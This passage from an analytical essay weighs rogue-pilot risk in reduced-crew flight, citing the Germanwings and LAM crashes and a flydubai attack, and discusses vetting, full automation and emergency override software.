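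Nobody has a reliable figure for r, but past cases suggest that attackers see a colleague as an obstacle. On LAM Mozambique Flight 470 in 2013 and Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015, a pilot waited until the other had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the ground. A colleague's presence may therefore deter some attempts, an effect the formula leaves out. In extended minimum-crew operations, every pilot would spend two hours of the flight alone behind a locked door.

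Less extreme conflict between pilots can also endanger a flight. Fortune (2023) reports that a US grand jury indicted a co-pilot for allegedly threatening in 2022 to shoot the captain if the captain diverted the flight for a sick passenger. A single pilot with an AI assistant would not have had that argument, but would also have had no other pilot to challenge a bad decision.

Full automation would remove attackers from the cockpit, but someone could still attack the software or the data link from the ground, perhaps on many aircraft at once. Better vetting would respond more directly to the flydubai case. Officials told the Associated Press that Oman had earlier barred the co-pilot from flying because of concerns about extremist views. In *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026), airline executives acknowledge that screening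 can't catch everyone.

An emergency system could instead reject a pilot's commands and land the aircraft, much as Autoland does. It would have to distinguish an attack from a legitimate manoeuvre. Software could probably recognise a fall of 14,000 feet in 30 seconds, which is several times faster than an emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure. But the Germanwings co-pilot set the autopilot to descend, and the aircraft went down at about 3,500 feet per minute, which is not unusual for an airliner. To stop that attack, the software would have had to determine that there was no reason to descend over the Alps, with enough certainty to take control from the only person in the cockpit.
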